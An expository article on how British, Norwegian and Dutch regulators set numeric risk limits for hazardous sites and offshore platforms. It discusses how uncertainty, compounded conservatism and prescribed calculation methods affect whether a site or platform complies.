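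The limit on major accidents has been exceeded more often. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, reports that HSE estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites were above it. HSE consulted the public and began testing ways to account for societal risk in planning decisions around such sites.

### Uncertainty in the 2001 framework

Appendix 1 of the 2001 document describes how HSE moves gradually from calculation to precaution as uncertainty increases. Where assessors understand both the likelihood and the consequences of an event, they carry out a conventional risk assessment and test its assumptions. If the likelihood is highly uncertain, they assume that the event will happen and concentrate on its consequences. If the consequences are highly uncertain, they deliberately assign some consequences to the hazard. The appendix does not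 ask for a mean, a median, a percentile or an upper confidence bound.

The main text mentions confidence limits as an established way to represent uncertainty from sparse data, but HSE does not ask anyone to compare such a limit with its criteria. HSE recommends sensitivity analysis, safety factors and "credible scenarios", which range from a most likely worst case to the worst possible case. For example, assessors might assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer, which would lead to very strict controls.

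This approach makes greater uncertainty count against the operator, as a rule based on the mean usually does, but leaves how much it counts to judgement. The plant in the earlier example meets a limit of 10⁻⁴ a year on the mean but exceeds it at the 90th percentile. HSE's guidance does not settle whether that plant complies.

HSE also builds caution into its assumptions about who is exposed. For nuclear sites, HSE describes hypothetical people whose habits would give them the highest realistically conceivable doses. One might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, and another someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout a release. These assumptions raise the estimated risk but are not part of any probability distribution.

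### Advice on building near hazardous sites

When a developer wants to build near a chemical plant, fuel store or pipeline, the local planning authority consults HSE, which advises for or against on safety grounds. The authority makes the decision. In 2001 HSE advised against most housing where the individual risk was above 10 in a million a year and raised no objection where it was below 1 in a million. Between those figures it considered the size of the development, how vulnerable the occupants would be and how long they would be exposed.

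Nussey and colleagues explain that HSE generally calculates the chance of receiving a dangerous dose of toxic gas or heat, rather than the chance of death. Such a dose would severely distress almost everyone, send a substantial fraction to a doctor, seriously injure some and possibly kill the most susceptible. A 10-in-a-million chance of that dose therefore means a smaller chance of death. The 2001 document is inconsistent on this point, because it defines the planning criteria by a dangerous dose in one paragraph and by death in the next.

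HSE has since turned the criteria into a lookup table. O'Donnell describes contours at 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million a year, which mark the outer edges of the inner, middle and outer zones. HSE now combines a development's zone with its sensitivity level, of which there are four. It advises against developments for the general public, such as ordinary housing, only in the inner zone. It advises against developments used by vulnerable people in the inner and middle zones, and against the largest of these in all three.

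HSE builds in caution when it draws the contours. According to Nussey and colleagues, its analysts make every attempt to use realistic assumptions, but prefer some overestimate where an assumption is clearly hard to justify. Expert judgement determines the size of the overestimate, which is also meant to offset causes of accidents that nobody can quantify, such as gross negligence. In 1988, HSE concluded that such causes might make the likely risk from nuclear power stations up to ten times higher than the risk calculated from plant failures.

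A site operator may have good reason to use a different estimate for the same plant. O'Donnell notes that operators assess risk partly to find and reduce the hazards that contribute most to it. They should use data from their own site as far as practicable, and may aim for a best estimate. Being more cautious about some hazards than others would distort their ranking and could lead the operator to spend money on the wrong ones.

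HSE draws a boundary that will stay in place for years, during which the plant and its management may change. It uses data typical of the industry and assumes that the operator will store as much hazardous material as its legal consent allows, because the operator could do so at any time without asking. HSE also argues that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little compared with making an existing development safe.

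If HSE used a failure rate three times the realistic one and calculated a risk of 15 in a million a year for a proposed housing estate, it would advise against the estate. With the realistic rate, the best estimate would be 5 in a million, which would put the estate in the middle zone, where HSE does not object to ordinary housing.

Not all of HSE's assumptions are cautious. Nussey and colleagues say that risk assessments generally assume that management is of at least average standard. O'Donnell adds that HSE assumes all reasonably practicable safety measures are in place and maintained. If an operator neglects its plant, the risk estimate could be too low despite the caution elsewhere.

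### Modelling choices in RISKAT

HSE calculated these risks with a program called RISKAT, which it developed after critics at a 1981 public inquiry faulted HSE for not quantifying risk. An analyst chooses a representative set of possible releases and estimates how often each would occur, usually from failure rates collected across many plants. The program works out how the gas would spread in different weather, or how far the heat and blast of an explosion would reach. For each location, it adds up the frequencies of the releases that would give a person there at least the dangerous dose.

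Nussey and colleagues varied the inputs one at a time or compared published values, with these results:

| Choice | Effect on the calculated risk |
|---|---|
| Failure rates, across published sources | Factor of 10 or more |
| Breathing rate, for a potentially fatal dose 750 m away | Factor of about 30 |
| Liquefied-gas tank 80% or 40% full, at 200 m | Factor of 7 |
| Smooth or rough ground | Factor of up to about 4 |
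| Initial mixing of a chlorine release with air | Typically less than a factor of 3 |
| 30% more or less material released into the air | Factor of up to about 2 |

HSE adopted conventions for the two largest sources of variation. It generally based its assessments on one standard set of failure rates, so that sites would at least be treated consistently, and it fixed a single dangerous dose for each gas. Such conventions make the estimates for different sites comparable, but not more accurate. The Dutch government went further and prescribed the calculation itself.

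A model that predicts lower gas concentrations does not always give a lower estimate of risk. In trials with ammonia in the Nevada desert, HSE's model CRUNCH underpredicted the highest concentrations by a factor of up to four, while an American model, SLAB, matched them well. Yet when Nussey and colleagues used SLAB in RISKAT to assess a small chlorine plant, the risk close to the plant was about half the figure from HSE's own models. In a similar comparison for another gas, HSE's model predicted lower concentrations but wider clouds that took longer to pass, so the clouds gave the dangerous dose over a larger area. A third model, GASTAR, gave chlorine risks up to twice as high as HSE's.

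To make a cautious best estimate, analysts need to know which assumption gives the higher calculated risk, and here it was the model that looked less cautious. The cautious choice can also depend on location. A higher value for ground roughness raised the calculated risk near the plant and lowered it further away, so no single value was cautious for every house.

As an alternative, Nussey and colleagues considered running the calculations many times with randomly chosen inputs, as some organisations already did. This gives a distribution of results and hence a percentile. The computing power required held HSE back at the time, but that constraint has since largely disappeared.

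### Compounded caution

When analysts choose a cautious value for each of several inputs and multiply them, the result is much more cautious than any of the inputs. Take three independent factors with lognormal distributions of equal spread σ, and set each at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645σ above the median on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the result is 3 × 1.645σ above the median. The standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ, because independent errors partly cancel. The product is therefore

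3 × 1.645 / √3 = 2.85

standard deviations above its median, at about the 99.8th percentile. The chance that the true value is higher is about 1 in 460, not 1 in 20.

The percentile is the same whatever the spread, but the size of the overestimate is not. The table gives it for an error factor of 10:

| Factors at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Overestimate of the product's true 95th percentile |
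|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | None |
| 2 | 99.0th | 3.9 times |
| 3 | 99.8th | 19 times |
| 5 | 99.99th | 580 times |

These figures depend on the factors being independent and equally uncertain. If a single unknown drives all three factors up or down together, their product stays at the 95th percentile. If one factor is much more uncertain than the others, the product is close to the 95th. Three cautious inputs can give anything from 95% to 99.8% confidence, and an assessor who has not studied how the inputs are related cannot tell where in that range the result falls.

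The British nuclear industry describes this problem in an advisory guide, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015). The guide mainly concerns design basis analysis, in which engineers check that a plant's safeguards can cope with a defined set of faults. This analysis has to be conservative. For probabilistic analysis, which estimates risk, the forum says that analysts should normally use best estimates. "Best estimate" can mean several different values, and the forum considers the mean the most useful because it rises with uncertainty.

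The guide's examples come from real safety cases. One nuclear licensee routinely calculated both worst-case and best-estimate radiation doses, which differed by a factor of about 200. When the licensee reviewed its best estimate, it found so many cautious assumptions that it judged the estimate to be appropriately conservative. Analysts usually also choose a high value for the fraction of material that would escape in an accident, but the forum says the size of the overestimate is not generally known.

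Excess caution can do harm as well as waste money. At one site, engineers overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened, because the radiation was too weak to trigger the system. An exaggerated accident risk may also delay the removal of hazardous waste or lead to extra inspections, during which maintenance workers receive real doses. The opposite danger is that engineers may cite the same hidden margin in answer to one new problem after another until they have used it up.

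The forum recommends setting about two inputs near their 95th percentiles and the rest at their means. It adapted this rule from an American bulletin, which advised using high values for one or two inputs to get a result comparable to the true 95th percentile. For three independent lognormal factors, the forum's rule gives roughly the 98th percentile at an error factor of 3 and the 99th at an error factor of 10. With six factors, it gives roughly the 97th and 99th respectively. The rule is somewhat stricter than 95%, but its results stay within a narrow range. Setting all six inputs at their 95th percentiles would leave only a 1 in 36,000 chance that the true value is higher.

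### The mean for radioactive-waste disposal

British practice for radioactive-waste repositories is to compare the mean, or expectation value, of individual risk after closure with a target. Using the mean avoids compounding conservatism, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. For three such factors, each with an error factor of 10, the mean of the product is 19 times the product of the medians, at about the 89th percentile. Setting each factor at its 95th percentile would give 1,000 times the product of the medians.

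The mean can instead meet a target only because a serious outcome is unlikely. Suppose a repository has a target of 1 in a million a year, and there is a 1% chance that people in the far future will dig a well into contaminated groundwater. If they do, each of them will face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The mean risk is 1 in a million a year, so the repository just meets the target. An assessor who followed HSE's advice on credible scenarios might assume the well exists and find a risk 100 times the target.

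Both calculations use the same facts. A developer could instead follow the Environment Agency's project on expectation values and report the 1% and the 1 in 10,000 separately. The regulator could then decide whether a small chance of such a risk is tolerable.

### Good practice before the limit

The main objection to unquantified caution is that nobody knows what confidence it achieves. As with aircraft systems, two sites could report the same figure even though one figure is close to a median and the other is at the 99.8th percentile. HSE's 2001 document contains a reply, although HSE did not write it as one, which is that the limits play only a small part in deciding what a site must do.

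HSE first expects operators to follow established good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates". Where good practice is missing or inadequate, it looks for further measures. It says, for example, that it would not license a Chernobyl-type reactor in Britain, because the nuclear reaction could speed up if the cooling water boiled. That judgement rests on the design, so choosing a different statistic would not change it. Operators must also reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so meeting the limit is not enough.

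The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE and became a stand-alone regulator in 2014, takes the same position in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). The law requires operators to do what is reasonably practicable, but not to make a risk tolerable or broadly acceptable. ONR uses those categories as a matter of policy to decide where to direct its attention. Its nine numeric targets for nuclear safety are not mandatory, apart from the legal limits on radiation doses.

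When a plant exceeds one of ONR's upper levels, ONR considers shutting it down or restricting it. ONR allows the plant to continue operating only if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term. It also looks for a longer-term plan to reduce the risk. ONR acknowledges that shutting down some stores of hazardous material would not reduce the risk.

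An unstated confidence level matters less when a missed target leads to this kind of review. But this argument depends on there being good practice to follow, and HSE accepts that there may be none for new or poorly studied hazards. The argument is also weak for planning advice, because HSE has already assumed that the operator is taking every reasonably practicable measure, so the calculated contour largely decides the advice. Ordinary housing is in the inner zone at a risk of 11 in a million a year and in the middle zone at 9 in a million, so a slightly more cautious failure rate is enough to reverse HSE's advice.

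## Offshore petroleum rules since 1981 and Norway's turn to uncertainty

Since 1981, Norway has had a numeric limit on accidents that disable offshore platforms, currently 1 in 10,000 a year. In 2015, the Norwegian regulator stopped defining risk in terms of probability and now defines it as the consequences of an activity, with associated uncertainty. Researchers who advised the regulator doubt that a calculated frequency can show whether an unfamiliar kind of platform is safe enough, whichever statistic the analyst reports.

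The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate oversaw petroleum safety until 2004, when the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) took over. The PSA became the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil, in 2024.

### The 1981 guidelines

The Directorate's 1981 guidelines applied to a platform's design concept, before engineers settled the details. Cox (1990), in *The Application of Risk Assessment to Existing Installations*, explains that the guidelines divided accidents into two classes. The platform had to survive "design accidental events" without serious loss. "Residual accidental events" were too extreme for it to withstand, and the Directorate limited their combined frequency to roughly 1 in 1,000 per platform per year.

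Suppose a proposed platform would not survive a fire on a riser (the pipe that connects it to a seabed pipeline), a well blowout or a heavy ship collision. Analysts expect these accidents at rates of 6 × 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, respectively. The total of 1.3 × 10⁻³ is over the limit. If the designers strengthen the legs enough to withstand the ship, the collision becomes a design event and the total falls to 9 × 10⁻⁴.

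Norwegian rules now describe survival in terms of "main safety functions", which give people on board time to escape. The structure must stay up until everyone has left, and the accident must not spread and injure people outside the area where it began. Control rooms and safe areas must stay usable, and people need at least one escape route from wherever they are. A fire that kills everyone in one module does not breach the criterion if all these functions survive, so a separate limit has to cover the risk to individual workers.

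To calculate how often such losses would occur, analysts typically start with several hundred representative events, including gas leaks, blowouts and dropped objects. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever the outcome could differ, depending for example on whether the gas ignites or the water sprays start.

Take a large gas leak that happens once in 100 years. If 1 leak in 20 ignites, and the valves fail to cut off the gas in 1 fire out of 10, a long fire occurs at a rate of

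10⁻² × 1/20 × 1/10 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

The analysts next compare the time the fire would take to weaken the steel or heat the firewalls with the time people need to escape. If the steel fails before people can escape, a main safety function is lost, and the 5 × 10⁻⁵ counts toward the limit.

Cox credits the guidelines with a major effect on design. Statfjord A, an earlier platform, was roughly square and somewhat cluttered. Gullfaks A, which came after the guidelines, was long enough to separate the living quarters from the hazardous areas, and had straight escape routes, blast-resistant firewalls and free-fall lifeboats. The numeric limit's contribution is harder to show. Haugen (2021), in *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia*, asked whether the fortieth anniversary of acceptance criteria was a celebration or a wake. He pointed out that Norwegian offshore safety had improved greatly,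 but that so much had changed that nobody could be sure what had worked.

### The 10⁻⁴ rule

Havtil's *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*, part of the Facilities Regulations, contains the current limit. Accidental or environmental loads with an annual likelihood of 10⁻⁴ or more must not cause the loss of a main safety function. A load could be the heat of a fire, the pressure of an explosion or the force of a wave. The limit applies to loads rather than to the total that Cox describes. The two are compatible because ten kinds of accident at 10⁻⁴ each would add up to 10⁻³.

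The regulation does not specify a compliance statistic for this likelihood, and the choice affects how strong the platform has to be. Suppose an analyst's median estimate is that an explosion will exceed a pressure of 0.5 bar with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, and that the frequency falls tenfold for every extra 0.4 bar. The estimate has an error factor of 10 at every pressure. The wall around the living quarters then needs a different strength under each statistic:

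| Statistic that has to meet 10⁻⁴ a year | Pressure the wall must withstand |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 bar |
| Mean | 0.67 bar |
| 95th percentile | 0.90 bar |

Some caution comes from fixed assumptions. Engineers may not count on fire water to reduce a fire or explosion load, and they have to combine functional and environmental loads in the most unfavourable way. These assumptions make the design stronger, but as with HSE's cautious best estimates, nobody can say what level of confidence they provide. They also do not compensate for errors in the estimated frequency of gas leaks.

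### The British temporary refuge

Britain had no comparable requirement when fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. According to Cox, nobody had carried out a full risk analysis of a platform in the British sector before then. Pape (1992) attributes many of the deaths to uncertainty and confusion in the accommodation block. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every installation have a temporary refuge, where people can gather while they decide whether to fight the accident, wait or leave. HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges* explains that each refuge must have a defined standard of survival against hazards such as smoke and toxic gas.

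A refuge is "impaired" when it can no longer protect the people inside for as long as they need. HSE's *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, a guide for inspectors, gives 10⁻³ a year as the generally accepted threshold for an intolerable frequency of impairment. An operator whose frequency is below the threshold must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as elsewhere in British regulation.

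HSE wrote the guide because some operators and consultants were understating how often a refuge would be impaired. They multiplied the yearly frequency by the fraction of the year when people were on board, but still reported the result as a yearly frequency. If an accident would impair a refuge 5 × 10⁻³ times a year and crews visit for 30 days a year, this method gives 4 × 10⁻⁴, which looks tolerable even though the true frequency is five times the threshold. HSE accepts an adjustment for time on board in calculations of individual risk, but not in calculations of how often the refuge would be impaired.

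If a refuge is at or near the threshold, the guide allows the operator to recalculate with less conservative assumptions, but the operator must document and justify every reduction in conservatism. The guide does not require a percentile or an upper confidence bound. An operator could lower its estimate from 1.2 × 10⁻³ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ without altering the refuge, provided the inspector accepts the reasons. Inspectors can therefore prevent arbitrary reductions, but the guide does not specify how conservative the first calculation should be.

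### Criteria set by the companies

Norway next made oil companies responsible for setting their own risk targets, which it calls "risk acceptance criteria". This followed from a principle called internal control, introduced in guidelines in 1979 and made part of the regulations in 1985. The company holding the licence must ensure that it complies with every safety rule, and the authorities supervise its system for doing so. The Directorate reasoned that platforms differ too much for one set of technical solutions, so the regulator should state the safety objectives and let companies choose how to meet them (Aarstad, 1990, *The Norwegian Regulations Concerning Risk Assessment and Their Implications in Emergency Planning*).

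Aarstad acknowledged that letting companies define acceptable risk might seem naive. She answered that the authorities would set the minimum level of safety in detailed regulations on particular subjects. The companies' own criteria would mostly cover rare accidents with severe consequences for the whole platform.

By then the Directorate had nine years' experience of risk analysis, some of it bad. Aarstad reported that analyses "can be faked" or performed "as a mathematical game". Some companies had ordered them only to satisfy the authorities, with no intention of using them in decisions. The new regulations therefore required companies to check that the assumptions behind a calculation held on the platform.

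Companies still have a commercial reason to choose criteria that their designs will easily meet. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012) argues that the industry should not set them. The economic case is that a major accident often costs society more than it costs the company, so a limit that is right for the company can be too lax for everyone else. Gerhard Ersdal of the PSA accepts this in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, where he describes weak criteria as the right choice from a business perspective.

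### What Aven, Vinnem and colleagues objected to

Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem, two Norwegian risk researchers, questioned the whole practice in the 2000s. In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria* (2005), they describe a common belief among Norwegian practitioners that a risk analysis is meaningless without an upper limit to compare it with. Norway also had a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, but the criteria played a more active part there than in Britain.

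Fifteen years later, the PSA commissioned Aven and five others to evaluate the criteria. In its brief, reproduced in *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), the regulator complained that many analyses compared a platform with criteria that it met by a wide margin. It said companies were using risk analysis largely for "trivial" verification, when they could have used it to compare designs and find improvements. The PSA doubted that this practice served the aim in NORSOK Z-013, the industry's standard for risk analysis, that acceptance criteria should help bring about an achievable level of risk.

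Abrahamsen and colleagues object mainly that a calculated probability shows little of the uncertainty behind it. Ersdal writes the probability of an accident A as P(A | K), where K is the knowledge the analyst relies on. Two analysts can report the same probability from very different knowledge.

Suppose two platforms each have an estimated frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year for the long gas fire in the earlier example. On the first, the 1-in-20 chance of ignition is based on decades of leaks on similar platforms. On the second, which has a new layout, an engineer guessed the same figure. If the true chance on the second platform is 1 in 5, the frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, twice the limit.

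An analyst could respond by giving the second platform a wider distribution, which would raise its mean and its 95th percentile. This would help with known doubts about the ignition figure, but the distribution would still depend on the same knowledge K and leave out any accident that nobody has thought of. Choosing a higher percentile therefore answers only part of the objection. Abrahamsen and colleagues also want companies to review the knowledge itself, look for potential surprises and make the platform robust against them.

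The critics also argue that a company has no reason to improve once it has met a limit. Ersdal adds that meeting a criterion may take money from other safety measures and so reduce safety overall. He finds that the alternative of relying on the duty to reduce risk further seldom works as intended. The duty depends on someone actively looking for good measures, but companies often use calculations of expected present value instead, which favour development and growth over protection.

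### The 2015 definition of risk

On 1 January 2015, the PSA changed the definition of risk in its guidelines from a combination of probability and consequence to "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty". The new definition covers everything the old one did, since probability is one way to express uncertainty, but a company can no longer fully describe a risk by giving only a probability and a number of deaths.

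The change appears in the guidelines to section 11 of the Framework Regulations, which concerns the principles of risk reduction. The PSA's *Clarification of the risk concept* says the regulator wanted to stop people from taking important decisions "on too flimsy a basis". Every risk assessment rests on assumptions, experience and accumulated knowledge, and the PSA was concerned with how to determine whether these are sound enough. A company reporting 5 × 10⁻⁵ would thus have to be able to explain why the 1-in-20 ignition figure was credible. Havtil's *Aerial perspective on risk* lists the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico among the accidents that drew attention to uncertainty and the level of knowledge.

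The PSA also said that the new wording "imposes no new requirements". The PSA did not require a confidence level or say how heavily weaker knowledge should count against a company.

The numeric limits also remained after the definition of risk changed. The section of the Facilities Regulations containing the 10⁻⁴ rule last changed on the day the new definition took effect, and it still includes that figure. Havtil also prohibits placing people or safety equipment where waves with an annual likelihood above 10⁻² could reach them. Norwegian platform designers still have to calculate frequencies and compare them with fixed numbers.

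### Strength of knowledge

If uncertainty matters as much as probability, companies need some way to report it. The method that Ersdal presents is to grade the strength of the knowledge behind an analysis. His test is whether separate teams of analysts would get the same result:

| Grade | Would different teams agree? | Typical case | Suitable basis for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes, even if each is free to choose its methods and data | A well-known type of platform in a well-known area | Good practice or numeric criteria |
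| Medium | Only if someone fixes the methods and data for them | A new area or a new concept, such as floating wind | Qualitative criteria, possibly with numeric ones |
| Weak | No; the analysis only gives insight and helps to compare options | A prototype with little data and unproven methods | Caution, with a focus on robustness |

Abrahamsen and colleagues similarly conclude that an upper limit on a calculated risk is useful only where uncertainty is fairly small. In the best-understood cases, they think companies could replace the limit with specific design requirements that have worked before. Someone would still have to check for surprises, such as a supposedly standard system that is not standard. Numeric limits would therefore have a narrow role, between designs too unfamiliar for a reliable calculation and those familiar enough for proven requirements.

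For unfamiliar designs, they suggest a qualitative criterion. The company would have to argue that the risk is no higher than the level established in the industry. Its argument would cover possible events and their consequences, the barriers against them, the probabilities, the strength of the knowledge and the platform's robustness.

The grades also have weaknesses. Agreement between teams shows that a result is reproducible, but the result may still be wrong. If the whole industry relies on one record of gas leaks and that record is incomplete, every team will underestimate the risk by a similar amount, and the knowledge will look strong. Companies are also unlikely to pay for several independent analyses, so the grade will usually depend on whether a platform resembles the typical cases. Abrahamsen and colleagues admit that complex situations are not always easy to recognize.

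The knowledge grades also do not change the calculated frequency. A platform with a calculated frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and weak knowledge still meets the 10⁻⁴ rule numerically, and whether the weak grade should prevent its approval is a matter of judgement.

### Enforcement without a number

A rule that depends on judgement is harder to enforce. An inspector can easily see that 2 × 10⁻⁴ exceeds 10⁻⁴, but to reject a qualitative argument the inspector has to dispute the company's reasoning, often with less knowledge of the platform. Ersdal concedes that audits could become more difficult because auditors cannot always easily see which criteria a company has used. Abrahamsen and colleagues recognise that clear limits help people communicate and decide consistently, and can protect safety from short-term interests, but they consider the strength of these arguments debatable.

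Ersdal replies that inspectors would instead look at how a company meets the general principles of risk management and how it improves its understanding of risk, with more weight on knowledge and robustness than on calculated indices. He expects companies to find ways to document their judgements as they develop these processes.

Compliance with numeric rules is also harder to check than it appears. The British operators who adjusted for time on board reported figures that seemed to meet the threshold, and inspectors had to examine the calculation to find the problem. The analyses that Aarstad called faked also contained numbers. But in both cases the regulator had something specific to correct. If a company only states that its knowledge is strong, an inspector who disagrees has no calculation to redo.

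The critics of the old system disagree on a replacement. Vinnem, Aven's co-author in 2005, wrote a separate report through his firm, Preventor, to supplement the 2020 evaluation. In his seminar slides, *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?*, Vinnem (2021) says that the evaluation omitted or treated too briefly how conditions in the industry had changed since 2005, and especially since 2015. He adds that neither report examined which measures had produced the industry's good results. His report became the basis for an option in which the regulator imposes more requirements, whereas one of the options from Abrahamsen and colleagues gives companies more freedom.

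### Practice since 2015

The industry association, Norwegian Oil and Gas, responded within a year with *Enhanced risk assessment and management* (2015), for which a working group started from the new definition and reviewed how companies analysed risk. The group proposed making the analyses more effective while maintaining and developing the existing level of safety. A joint industry project, RISP (2019), developed simpler methods for well-known designs, in which engineers follow established solutions. For these platforms, the turn to uncertainty has meant less calculation, so companies can put that effort into less familiar problems.

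Research on the wider effects consists largely of interviews. For *Risk in transit*, Haavik, Kongsvik and Vigen (2023) interviewed consultants and oil company employees, and *Redefinition of Risk in Norwegian Petroleum* (2023) draws on interviews with seven operational decision-makers. Such interviews can show how people understand the definition but not whether platforms have become safer.

The regulator's observations suggest that practice changed slowly. In 2020, five years after the new definition, the regulator complained about trivial verification. Ersdal repeats the complaint almost word for word in slides he prepared in 2023, while a further evaluation was under way. He also warns that whichever regime the authorities choose, companies will probably carry on much as before unless the regulator explains what the change means and gives practical examples.

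That further evaluation compared four approaches, which Havtil's *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria* lists:

1. Regulations that state the principles of risk management and leave the methods to companies.
2. Intermediate solutions.
3. The current system with improvements.
4. More extensive requirements from the regulator.

Havtil's *Praktisk vurdering av potensielle regelverkstilpasninger* attributes the first three to the 2020 evaluation and the fourth to Preventor. A provisional scoring in Ersdal's slides favours the first approach for ensuring minimum safety at every grade of knowledge, and rates prescriptive criteria well only where knowledge is strong. The first approach scores worst, however, on how much the regulations would have to change.

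Havtil says the comparison is part of the basis for its further work on acceptance criteria, but it has not announced a decision to adopt any of the four. The 10⁻⁴ rule remains in force and still does not specify which statistic to use when judging compliance.

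## Prescribed calculations in Dutch external-safety policy since the 1980s

Dutch law bars new houses, schools and hospitals from land where someone who stayed there would have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by an accident at a nearby hazardous site. The law also prescribes the software, accident scenarios and failure frequencies for calculating that chance, so that every analyst should get the same result. Authorities compare the result with the limit without stating a confidence level.

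### The two criteria and their legal status

The two Dutch criteria for "external safety", the protection of people outside a hazardous site, date from government policy papers of the 1980s. One limits individual risk, defined for each location as the yearly probability that a person who stayed there continuously, outdoors and unprotected, would die in an accident with dangerous substances. Vulnerable buildings must be outside the contour around the site where this risk is 10⁻⁶ a year.

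The other criterion is a line on the F-N curve for societal risk. The frequency of accidents that kill N or more people should not exceed

F = 10⁻³ / N² a year,

which is 10⁻⁵ for ten deaths and 10⁻⁷ for a hundred. An accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer. At 50 deaths the line is at 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, 500 times lower than HSE's limit for accidents of that size. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, list this line for new and existing plants alike. The individual limit was then 10⁻⁶ for new plants and 10⁻⁵ for existing ones.

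The two criteria have never had the same legal force. A 2004 decree known as Bevi made the individual limit binding but set no limit for societal risk, as *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013) explains. The societal-risk line was only an "orientation value", so a local authority could approve a project above it but had to weigh the societal risk and justify any change in that risk.

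The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 1 January 2024, kept the 10⁻⁶ contour but largely replaced the F-N curve with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds (Post, *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*, 2023). *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a ministry note published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer), describes these as areas where people inside buildings may be insufficiently protected without extra measures. Analysts draw them from how far the heat, blast or gas would reach, and local authorities then decide for themselves what to build there. A municipal policy from the Rotterdam region, published in the official gazette Gemeenteblad (2026), still tests calculated societal risk against the orientation value, the old F-N line.

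### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Before the law prescribed the calculation, the position of a risk contour depended on who calculated it. A European project called ASSURANCE, which Lauridsen and colleagues describe, measured how much results varied between analysts. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and HSE analysed the same ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks. The teams worked from the same documents, made one visit and questioned the staff.

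Each team analysed the plant with its own methods and also assessed a common list of eleven accidents. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh only counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause it.

The six sets of frequencies differed by up to four orders of magnitude. Part of the spread came from misunderstandings about the plant. For one 10-inch pipe, the teams assumed lengths of between 10 and 900 metres, and some had it in use all year while another allowed 20 hours. The organisers therefore fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest:

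| Accident | First round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues put the remaining spread at one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck unloading arm. This understates the spread, since their own figures for the ship arm and the truck's tank are also outside that range. The outlier for the truck arm came from a team that included causes such as a truck moving off during unloading. No generic data existed for these causes, so the team guessed, and its guesses dominated the result. Without that team's estimate, the spread for the truck arm is a factor of 40.

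Five teams produced contours that could be compared, and the average radii of their 10⁻⁶ contours were 820, 925, 1,150, 1,325 and 1,676 metres. If the contours were circles, a house 1,000 metres from the plant would have been legal according to two teams and illegal according to three. The 10⁻⁵ contour varied more, from 125 to 1,310 metres. For societal risk, the organisers invented a dense population close to the plant, and every team that calculated a curve found that it lay far above the Dutch line. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, where the line allows ten deaths, the estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000.

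This spread reflects differences in judgement and national habit as well as lack of knowledge, so it does not measure epistemic uncertainty alone. But asking each team for a 95th percentile would not have solved the problem. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the differences between teams.

The Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) made a similar comparison in the Netherlands. For RIVM's *Benchmark risk analysis models* (2002), analysts with five different sets of tools assessed an imaginary plant. They were all supposed to follow the national guidelines, known as the "coloured books". Their results were mostly within one order of magnitude of each other, a great improvement on earlier exercises. But every participant had departed from the guidelines somewhere, because of the software, for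 convenience or on principle. RIVM did not expect local authorities to notice such departures, and thought further improvement would be difficult unless the guidelines became a legal requirement.

### One program for every site

In 2006 the Dutch government selected a single program for calculating risk, SAFETI-NL, a restricted version of a commercial package, and in 2008 it made the program compulsory. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) attributes this to the need for legal certainty, meaning that whether a site met the limit should not depend heavily on an expert's judgement or choice of model.

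A manual fixed most of what the analyst would otherwise have decided. According to RIVM's *Wat is een QRA* (2009), it replaced the part of the coloured books on industrial sites and spelled out the scenarios more explicitly. Calculation rules under the Environment and Planning Act have since replaced the manual. Geertzema, Pompe and Uijt de Haag (2025) report in *Safeti-NL versie 9.2* that version 9.2 of the program, with updated rules, has been compulsory since 1 January 2025.

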